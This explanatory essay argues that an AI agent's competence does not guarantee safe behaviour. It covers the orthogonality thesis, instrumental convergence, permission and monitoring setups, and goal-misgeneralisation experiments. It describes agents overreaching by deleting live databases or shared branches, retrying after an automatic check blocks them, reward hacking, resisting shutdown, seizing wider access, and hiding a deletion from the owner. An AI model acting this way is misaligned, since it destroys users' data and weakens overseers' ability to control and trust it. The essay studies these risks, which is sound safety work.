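# Capability and character: why a powerful agent's competence does not guarantee safe behaviour

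## What the claim says: ability, tendency and setting

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's behalf. An agent that can rebuild a company's database can also delete it, because both jobs take the same login, commands and knowledge of the data's layout, and rebuilding often starts with deleting. The agent's skill, its tendencies and what its surroundings allow all affect when it will delete something and whether it will ask first.

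AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, distinguish an agent's capability from its character. Its capability is what it can bring about when it tries, given its tools and time. Its character is its set of stable tendencies to act one way rather than another when it has several options. People who test AI systems usually say "propensity" instead of "character". Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, also prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded. Character in this sense does not imply consciousness, so a chess program that always trades queens early has a character.

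Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, stable features that link conditions to behaviour, much as fragility links being dropped to breaking. A glass may be fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Similarly, an agent with a clean record may never have met the conditions in which it would delete the wrong thing.

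As quantities the two differ. In a standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success at a task only ever rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − d))

where θ is ability, d the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the rise, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed a curve with two edges for propensities:

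P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, l and u mark the band in which that strength suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Success falls off on both sides of the band. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system that picks the $500 gamble and a timid one that picks the certain $10 both do worse on average than a moderate one that picks the $30 gamble, however good their arithmetic. Similarly, a system with too little caution about deleting data loses records, while one with too much leaves the job unfinished.

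### How an agent acts, and what surrounds it

Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text until it can continue a text plausibly. The model by itself only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a request and writes a next step, often after some reasoning text (its chain of thought). If the step is a tool call, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the work is finished or someone stops it.

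Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This can raise ability and shift tendencies at the same time. It also strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend.

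Permissions are the rules for which of an agent's tool calls run at once, which wait for approval and which never run. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can freely read files and make edits inside the project, while most other actions, including shell commands, go to a second model that can block them.

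The deployment setup is everything around the model that shapes what its actions can do: instructions, permissions, network access, isolation, approval steps, monitoring and ways to stop it. A sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems, is also part of the setup. Policy researchers often speak of "affordances". Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) uses the term for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Affordances determine which of its capabilities a system can use at the moment. When an agent needs an affordance to do its job, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends using permissions to narrow it. For example, an agent that must consult a database can have a read-only account.

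An agent's scope is the systems, data and actions that the people in charge meant it to use for a task, whether or not they said so. Its access often differs from its scope, since a login for the test database may also open the live one. Suppose someone asks an agent to rebuild the test database. If it writes a faulty script and loses half the test records, that is a misfire, meaning harm from an error or misunderstanding while the agent attempts the assigned task within its scope. If it rebuilds the live customer database instead, that is overreach, meaning action beyond the scope or access it was given. It is overreach even if the agent doesn't recognise the limit, for example because it mistook one database for the other.

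Others draw this line differently. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the independent evaluator METR grades overreach by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its scope. Anthropic separates "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent pursues the user's goal past what the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect. Some honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent believed was a test one, still count as overreach in the wide sense. The wide sense is useful because an investigator can establish what the agent touched before asking what it understood, but it leaves room for dispute when nobody stated the limits. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code base), and the agent began deleting those on the shared server, though the user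 may have meant only those on the local machine.

### Three claims about competence

Discussions of capable AI systems often run together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Competence does not guarantee safe behaviour.
- Competence does not make safe behaviour more likely.
- Competence makes safe behaviour less likely.

The claim is only that competence does not guarantee safe behaviour, so one capable agent that does harm through a misfire or overreach is enough to establish it. The orthogonality thesis, the philosophical view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is one reason to expect such cases, but the claim does not depend on anything so general.

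Single incidents cannot show whether competence makes agents safer, more dangerous or neither. Answering that requires comparing rates of harmful behaviour across agents of different ability, on similar tasks and in similar settings. Competence could plausibly help or hurt, because a more capable agent is better at telling a test server from a live one but also better at getting around access restrictions. The effect may well differ between misfires and overreach.

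Suppose an older model deletes the wrong thing in one task out of 1,000, and its more capable successor does so in one out of 10,000. The successor is more likely to behave safely, but safe behaviour is still not guaranteed. Over a million tasks, the successor would make about 100 wrong deletions.

### Trying, succeeding and being able to

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known statement of the distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calling an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This concerns the system's motives, "not … their knowledge or ability". An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction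 or fail to foresee a side effect. Christiano later used the more specific name "intent alignment", for example on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for software. A system is not necessarily trying to achieve the objective used to train it, just as evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet people do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. "What the person wants" is even harder to define. Whether a system is trying to do what a person wants is barely a meaningful question for very weak systems, since an assistant that cannot recognise its employer cannot be loyal or disloyal to them.

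An assistant that buys apples because of a false belief makes the same purchase as one that buys them for its own purposes. Character, as a tendency in behaviour, is easier to observe than motive, but it doesn't distinguish these two cases. The difference matters because better knowledge would correct the mistaken assistant but might not change the other. Even a well-meaning agent can do a great deal of damage if its assumptions are wrong, so good motives don't guarantee safety.

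European regulation adds a third part, the model's setting, to Christiano's two. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An appendix to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) sorts the sources of large-scale risk into "model capabilities", "model propensities", and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". Capabilities include offensive hacking and autonomous operation. Propensities are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", such as misalignment with human intent and lawlessness. Affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight.

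The boundaries between these categories are not exact. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, though many engineers would call it a lack of ability, and its heading for affordances also covers the number of users and the motives of attackers, which go well beyond the deployment setup. The distinction still has practical consequences. A company that wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one cannot rely on capability scores alone. There must also be no known difference in propensities or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk materially.

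METR organised its assessment of agents inside four AI companies in much the same way. Its researchers asked what actions the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful ones, and whether such attempts could succeed given the safeguards (*Progress Report*, 2026).

### An accounting formula

These questions fit into a simple product:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − b) × s

N is the number of occasions on which a harmful act is open to the agent, p the chance that it takes the act on such an occasion, b the chance that the setup stops it, and s the damage if nothing stops it. Character affects p, but so does capability, because p includes harmful acts taken by mistake. Capability also affects N and s, since a more capable agent has more harmful acts within reach and can do more damage with them. The setup determines b and can also lower N, for example by giving the agent no login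 for the live database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on propensities, in the context of losing control of AI, as the study of how often and why systems use dangerous capabilities. The formula leaves out motive, since p covers only how often.

Suppose a company's coding agents have 10,000 opportunities a year to issue a destructive command and do so once in every 1,000, which makes ten attempts a year. Suppose also that each command that goes through costs $50,000. Anthropic published measured values for b, the share of attempts that are blocked, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor swapped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

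| What stands in the way | b | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| A person approving each command | 0.136 | 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.864 × $50,000 = $432,000 |
| The automatic check | 0.89 | 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.11 × $50,000 = $55,000 |

The agents in both rows have the same ability and tendencies, but the harm differs almost eightfold. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was testing its own product. When it introduced the check, Anthropic also tried it on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the check missed 17% of them. If b were 0.83, the yearly harm would be $85,000. So b depends on the kind of act as well as the setup.

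The formula is only a way to organise its four terms, which are not independent. In the vendor's study, b depended on the number of prompts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent can also try again after being blocked. If each try has an independent 89% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of three tries gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Anthropic's system limits this by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row.

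People give abler agents more work and wider access, so the number of occasions for harm and its severity tend to grow with competence. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act similarly states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. If the probability of harm on each occasion falls to a tenth while the number of occasions rises a hundredfold, expected harm increases tenfold, even if severity stays the same.

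Using averages can also give a misleading estimate of the damage. Suppose half of the attempted acts would do $100 of damage and the setup stops 99% of them, while the other half would do $100,000 and it stops only 50%. Multiplying the average damage by the average failure rate gives about $12,800 per attempt. The true figure is about $25,000, because the setup fails more often on the more damaging acts. It is safer to calculate p × (1 − b) × s for each occasion and add the results. Even then, the expected value can be the same for a thousand small losses as for one enormous loss, so it is a poor guide when the enormous loss is irreversible.

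Finally, the formula doesn't account for the useful work that a setup prevents. Blocking everything brings b to 1 but makes the agent useless. When Anthropic's engineers added a second, more careful stage to their check, the share of harmless actions it blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overeager actions it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

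## The philosophical argument that intelligence does not fix goals

The orthogonality thesis, which gives one reason to expect capable agents that do harm, grew out of an older argument about human motivation. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can move people to act only when combined with a desire. A woman who knows that the corner shop sells bread and closes in ten minutes will go there now if she wants bread, but will stay indoors until it closes if she wants to avoid the shopkeeper. Learning more about the shop would help her carry out either plan without determining which one she prefers.

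In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this separation to artificial agents. He proposed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called intelligence and final goals orthogonal because neither determines the other. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips.

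The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which excludes wisdom and good judgement about what is worth wanting. He did not base the thesis on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

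The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), conceded that it is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

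### The construction argument

The simplest argument for the thesis describes how someone could build such an agent:

1. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at predicting what actions will lead to and at finding actions that achieve a given goal.
2. Someone could in principle build an agent out of separate parts. One part predicts the outcomes of each available action, and a utility function gives each outcome a score. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score.
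3. The predicting part works in the same way whatever the scores are. If a programmer substitutes another utility function, the agent ranks its actions differently but predicts and plans as well as before.
4. So for any agent of this design, however skilled, there could be an equally skilled one with almost any other goal.
5. A high level of skill therefore does not fix an agent's goals.

In symbols, the expected score of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action and U(o) is the outcome's score. Greater intelligence means more accurate values of P and a better search for actions, while U defines the goal.

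Suppose a planner has to rebuild a database. It predicts that backing up the records first will take three hours, with a 1% chance of losing them, and that deleting everything immediately will take one hour, with a 20% chance of losing them. Its utility function subtracts one point for each hour and a further penalty if the records are lost.

| Penalty for losing the records | Back up first | Delete at once | Choice |
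|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | −3 − 1 = −4 | −1 − 20 = −21 | Back up first |
| None | −3 | −1 | Delete at once |
| −100 points (a reward) | −3 + 1 = −2 | −1 + 20 = 19 | Delete at once |

The planners in the three rows make the same forecasts and do the same arithmetic, but the first is careful, the second is indifferent to the records and the third is a saboteur. Better forecasts would help all three, including the saboteur.

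The weak point is step 2. Armstrong noted that the conclusion is trivially true of agents with a separate utility function, but that neural networks and humans don't have one. A language model's tendencies are spread through the same billions of numbers as its knowledge, so nobody can simply swap one goal for another.

He therefore added arguments that don't depend on a particular design. One concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would follow from a decision. If someone could build an oracle, they could connect it to a much simpler agent with any goal. The simple agent would ask about the consequences of each option and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must then explain why nobody could build an oracle. They must also hold that, for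 some goals, a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build an efficient agent that pursued them.

Others reject the separation of intelligence from goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains the objection that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* relays the argument that a fully general planner, able to serve any goal, would need a prohibitive amount of resources, so real systems will specialise to some degree. Both points make it less likely that a real mind will divide neatly into a planner and a goal, but neither shows that a skilled mind must have good goals, because abilities and goals that develop together can still harm others.

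### Possible, buildable and likely

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims about highly intelligent agents with harmful or bizarre goals: that they are possible, that people could build them in practice, and that training is likely to produce them. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes part of the confusion to the name, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom made no such claim about how often intelligence and good goals go together.

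The construction argument supports the claim that such agents are possible. It also gives some support to the claim that people could build them, at least if they can build planners with replaceable goals. Armstrong added that for any goal a human has ever had, people who could build a human-level AI could probably build one with that goal. He accepted that his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. Bostrom also conceded in a footnote that although almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

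The argument does not support the claim that training is likely to produce harmful goals. A jockey two metres tall is possible but very unlikely, because of how racing selects its riders. Developers similarly aim for a narrow range of goals, and whether they succeed depends on their methods. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, considered it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, listed orthogonality and "alignment difficulty", the claim that giving an agent the desired values is hard, as separate premises, and thought it unclear whether the second is true.

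Human examples don't settle the matter either. Armstrong contrasted the humanitarian Charles Darwin with the vindictive Isaac Newton, but a handful of famous scientists cannot show whether intelligence and kindness are correlated. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objected that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can no longer regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". If education does tend to improve people, that is evidence about how learning usually affects goals, but it doesn't rule out well-educated villains.

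If a highly competent agent could have almost any goal, nobody can infer from its competence alone that it will behave well. That possibility is almost enough to show that competence does not guarantee safe behaviour. Armstrong saw the relevance of the orthogonality thesis for designers as "mainly limited to a warning" of this kind.

### Why access is useful for so many goals

An agent with a harmless goal can still have a reason to do harm, because some means are useful for almost any end. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk*, published in 2009, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to break into other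 machines, because more computing power would improve its play. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not regard them as inevitable.

Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some means suit a wide range of goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal can seek more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then use further resources to recount them, since each check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. It has no reason to stop unless something else has a higher expected score.

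For a coding agent, logins, computing time and permission to run commands have the same role. They help with repairing a website, rebuilding a database or analysing sales figures. An access restriction can therefore get in the way of an ordinary assignment, and an agent that gives great weight to finishing has a reason to get around it, even without a sinister final goal.

The same reasoning can keep an agent within its limits. If people will shut it down for using the wrong login, using the right one is the better way to finish its task. But Bostrom warned against relying on such motives, because an agent that cooperates only as a means to its goal will stop when cooperation no longer serves that goal. Its good behaviour would depend on its setup and might end if the monitoring changed.

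### How strong is the pull?

An agent can be unlikely to seek something that would be useful to it. Gallow gave the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help him pursue his ends but would take more time and risk than he thinks the money is worth. So he asked what we should expect an agent to choose when we know nothing about its desires.

He imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Before the draw, every possible outcome has the same expected value, and the agent is as likely to value an outcome above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much the agent values one outcome reveals nothing about how much it values the others. After the draw, the agent chooses whatever maximises its expected utility.

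Under these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely reverse, in which each outcome that was above average is equally far below it, and vice versa. If the original desires favour seizing a server over leaving it alone, the reversed desires favour leaving it alone by the same margin.

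Gallow found three biases when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to another. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. An act that could lead to any of several outcomes has an expected utility that averages their values, so it is rarely very high or very low. An act with one certain outcome gets that outcome's full value, which is more often extreme, and with three or more options the best one is usually an extreme one. If Gallow's random values also follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

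√(the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

For a certain outcome this is 1. For four equally likely outcomes it is √(4 × 1/16), or one half.

None of the three biases is a general bias towards survival or resources. An agent that enhances its own abilities may leave more to chance, since its later actions are hard to predict. An agent that likes having later choices might prefer repeated games of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because every round it survives brings another choice. A bias also need not make any particular act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

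Tarsney partly restored the case for convergence by defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about, counting each probability distribution over final outcomes as a separate result. If one situation allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the wider one. If the extra power extends the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run a small risk to get it.

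A small example shows how this fits with Gallow's result. Suppose an agent can keep its read-only access, which only lets it write a report, or take full access, which also lets it rebuild or delete the database. Its values for these outcomes are random, and it breaks ties by flipping a coin.

- If the agent doesn't care how it got its access, it takes full access whenever it most values rebuilding or deleting (two cases in three) and half the time when it most values the report. The chance is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.
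- If a report written within its original access counts for the agent as a different outcome from one written after taking more, there are four outcomes, and three of them require full access. The chance falls to 3/4.
- If taking full access led to one fixed result instead of a further choice, there would be only two outcomes to compare, and the chance would be 1/2.

So agents are drawn towards access when it brings further choices, but how strongly depends on whether they care about staying within their limits, which is a matter of character. In the second case, the quarter of agents that decline full access are those that most value writing the report within their original access. Developers don't draw an agent's goals at random, and they can try to train agents of this kind.

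Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no notion of power of this kind can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. He expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In ordinary cases, the agent's assigned task can supply some of the missing information, because people often know what they have asked the agent to do and can see what access would help with it.

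In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separated three claims that are often made together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argued that leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish the third claim.

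One of Thorstad's targets is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping an agent's options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there and staying. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

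Other philosophers dispute further parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for dangerous convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts are adequate.

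These criticisms most weaken the prediction of a takeover by default. Ordinary overreach requires only that an agent give finishing its task slightly more weight than respecting a limit, on one occasion when crossing the limit would help.

### Whether moral truth would move a rational agent

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths much as it does mathematical ones, and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) develops the idea that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values regardless of what its designers want.

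Intelligence would guarantee good behaviour in this way only if moral truths exist, intelligence is enough to grasp them, and grasping them is enough to move the agent to act. Hume rejected the last condition, while Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. Bostrom tried to avoid taking sides. He argued that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty that full understanding requires.

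He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, and might book all his painful operations for Tuesdays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a related distinction between what it is coherent for a person to intend, given their ends, and what they have reason to intend.

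A moral realist can object that Bostrom's argument works only because he defines "intelligence" to exclude moral understanding, and that perhaps no agent could run a company or a hospital without it. Armstrong had two replies. First, he quoted an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. That comparison is weak against modern language models, which, unlike chess programs, learn from an enormous amount of moral writing. In his second and better reply, he imagined a designer with immoral aims who builds a superintelligent agent, knows that intelligence is supposed to lead to morality, and uses every available trick to prevent it. The realist has to claim that all such attempts would fail.

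Even if the realists were right, that would not ensure that agents stay within their scope. An agent might become convinced, perhaps correctly, that a company has no right to keep its customers' medical records, and delete them without authorisation. It would have acted well by its own moral standards but still overreached. *Against Coercion* makes a version of this point by contrasting "natural alignment" of this kind with the present aim of keeping AI under human control.

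### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), object to how others use the orthogonality thesis. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument for existential risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept each premise on its own reading of "intelligence". But the first seems to require general intelligence like a human's, only greater, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a supplied goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

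Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On the usual story, this system can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a system that can reason beyond the board about electricity supplies and human opponents should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing, as people sometimes do.

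A defender of orthogonality may grant that the system can have all these thoughts. The thought that a switched-off machine loses is a prediction, and a planner uses it because being switched off affects the score. "Some things matter more than winning" is an evaluation, which requires some standard. If the system judges by its existing goals, reflection may just confirm them. Reflection could also lead it to revise its goals, but the new ones may not be better, since people who reflect seriously on how to live have become both aid workers and fanatics.

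Müller and Cannon considered two replies of this kind. One is that no goal is objectively better than another, which they say defenders of the risk argument would have to state openly and justify. The other is that an agent could see that its goals are wrong and still have no motive to change them. They think this is possible but needs much more argument. That demand is fair for anyone who predicts catastrophe. Someone who claims only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals has less to prove, because one possible agent that reflects and still keeps a harmful goal is enough.

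The objection also does not refute less ambitious warnings, since an agent can delete a live database without being a general superintelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly.

### Knowing what users meant and caring about it

Many stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that takes its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials. A common objection is that a system clever enough to do this would also know that nobody wanted it to.

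Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science-fiction plots to study how robots should behave. It presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence seem to acquire common sense naturally.

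The objection is strong against stories about literal-minded machines. An agent that understands ordinary speech is less likely to take "clean up the old files" as permission to erase a company's archive. Better understanding should therefore prevent some misfires, as well as overreach caused by mistaking where a limit lies.

But an agent can know what someone wants without caring about it. A confidence trickster often understands a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and uses that understanding to rob the victim. For the planner, knowing the user's intention improves P, the forecast of what will happen and who will object. What the user wants directly affects the choice only if U, the scoring of outcomes, gives it some weight. The indifferent planner in the database example could be 99% certain that the owner wants to keep the records and still score backing up first at −3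 and deleting at once at −1. If it learned that the owner would stop it on discovering the deletion, it might back up the records, or it might hide what it was doing.

An agent can also have good goals but lack the knowledge to achieve them, like Christiano's well-meaning assistant who buys the wrong fruit. Better information would be enough to correct that assistant, but the indifferent planner's values would have to change.

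A model's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it can identify what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how much those objections will affect its behaviour when it has tools, an unfinished task and a restriction in its way. Well-behaved systems also cannot refute the thesis that equally intelligent but badly behaved ones are possible, though they can make it more plausible that current training tends to produce understanding and good aims together.

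Thorstad accepts that systems can learn the wrong goal in training, and cites a simple agent that learned to collect keys in a game where it was supposed to use them to open chests. But he expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, much as they do in people. A language model can easily explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake, but someone would have to watch it play to find out whether it would avoid that mistake itself.

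## Training experiments that change behaviour and ability separately

The agent that hoarded keys comes from a line of experiments in which researchers trained a game-playing agent, changed the game and watched what it did next. Philosophical argument shows that skill and goals could vary independently, and experiments can show this happening in training, because researchers choose what to change and can measure both ability and behaviour before and after.

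### How a score can leave the goal open

In a hypothetical game, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid and has to collect a coin. The coin is in the top right corner in every training game. The designers award 10 points for touching the coin and deduct 1 point for each move. The shortest route takes six moves, so the best possible score is 4.

A different rule would award the 10 points for reaching the top right corner, with or without a coin in it. In every training game, the two rules give each route the same score. A route with two wasted moves, for example, scores 2 under both. Training adjusts the agent using only these scores, so it cannot favour an agent that goes for coins over one that goes for corners. A million more games of the same kind would not change this, because the two scores would still be identical.

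Then someone moves the coin to the bottom left corner, two moves from the start. Under the designers' rule, the scores are now:

| What the agent does | Coin in the top right (training) | Coin in the bottom left (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Goes to the top right corner | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |

The corner-seeker navigates as well as before, but it now does worse than an agent that never moves. If the designers had put the coin in the bottom left in 2% of the training games, the coin-seeker would have averaged 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 8 = 4.08 points in training and the corner-seeker 3.80. This small gap would tend to push the agent towards seeking the coin during training.

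Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of a neural network can both do well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it learns most easily. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a model in a new setting still has the skills for the intended goal but competently pursues another. A model counts as having the skills if a little further tuning would make it do the intended task well, so the term doesn't cover agents that become incompetent in the new setting.

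### Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong thing

The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere they could reach. The agents still competently reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. They had apparently learned to go right. Learning to head for the wall at the end of the level would have produced much the same behaviour, but further tests supported the first explanation.

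As in the grid example, a little variety helped a lot: placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the new levels, and more randomness improved it further. Variety was less effective in a maze experiment, in which the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a wider region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

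In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials). Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, which the training left open. The key-hoarding agent earned points only for opening chests, but it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it nothing.

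Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in different systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner showed it the right one. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it around an obstacle course, losing points all the way, even though it could observe the losses. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. It scored better stuck than when it skilfully followed the wrong partner, because a stuck agent doesn't usually lose points.

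The language model Gopher also made a mistake after being shown ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown quantities. In the examples, the computer first requested the unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

Later work found ways to reduce the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the levels with moved coins, without any reward information there, and generalised correctly to the coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that kept gathering shields after all the monsters were gone, because it had trained only on short games in which monsters were nearly always present. Agents trained on longer games did not do this.

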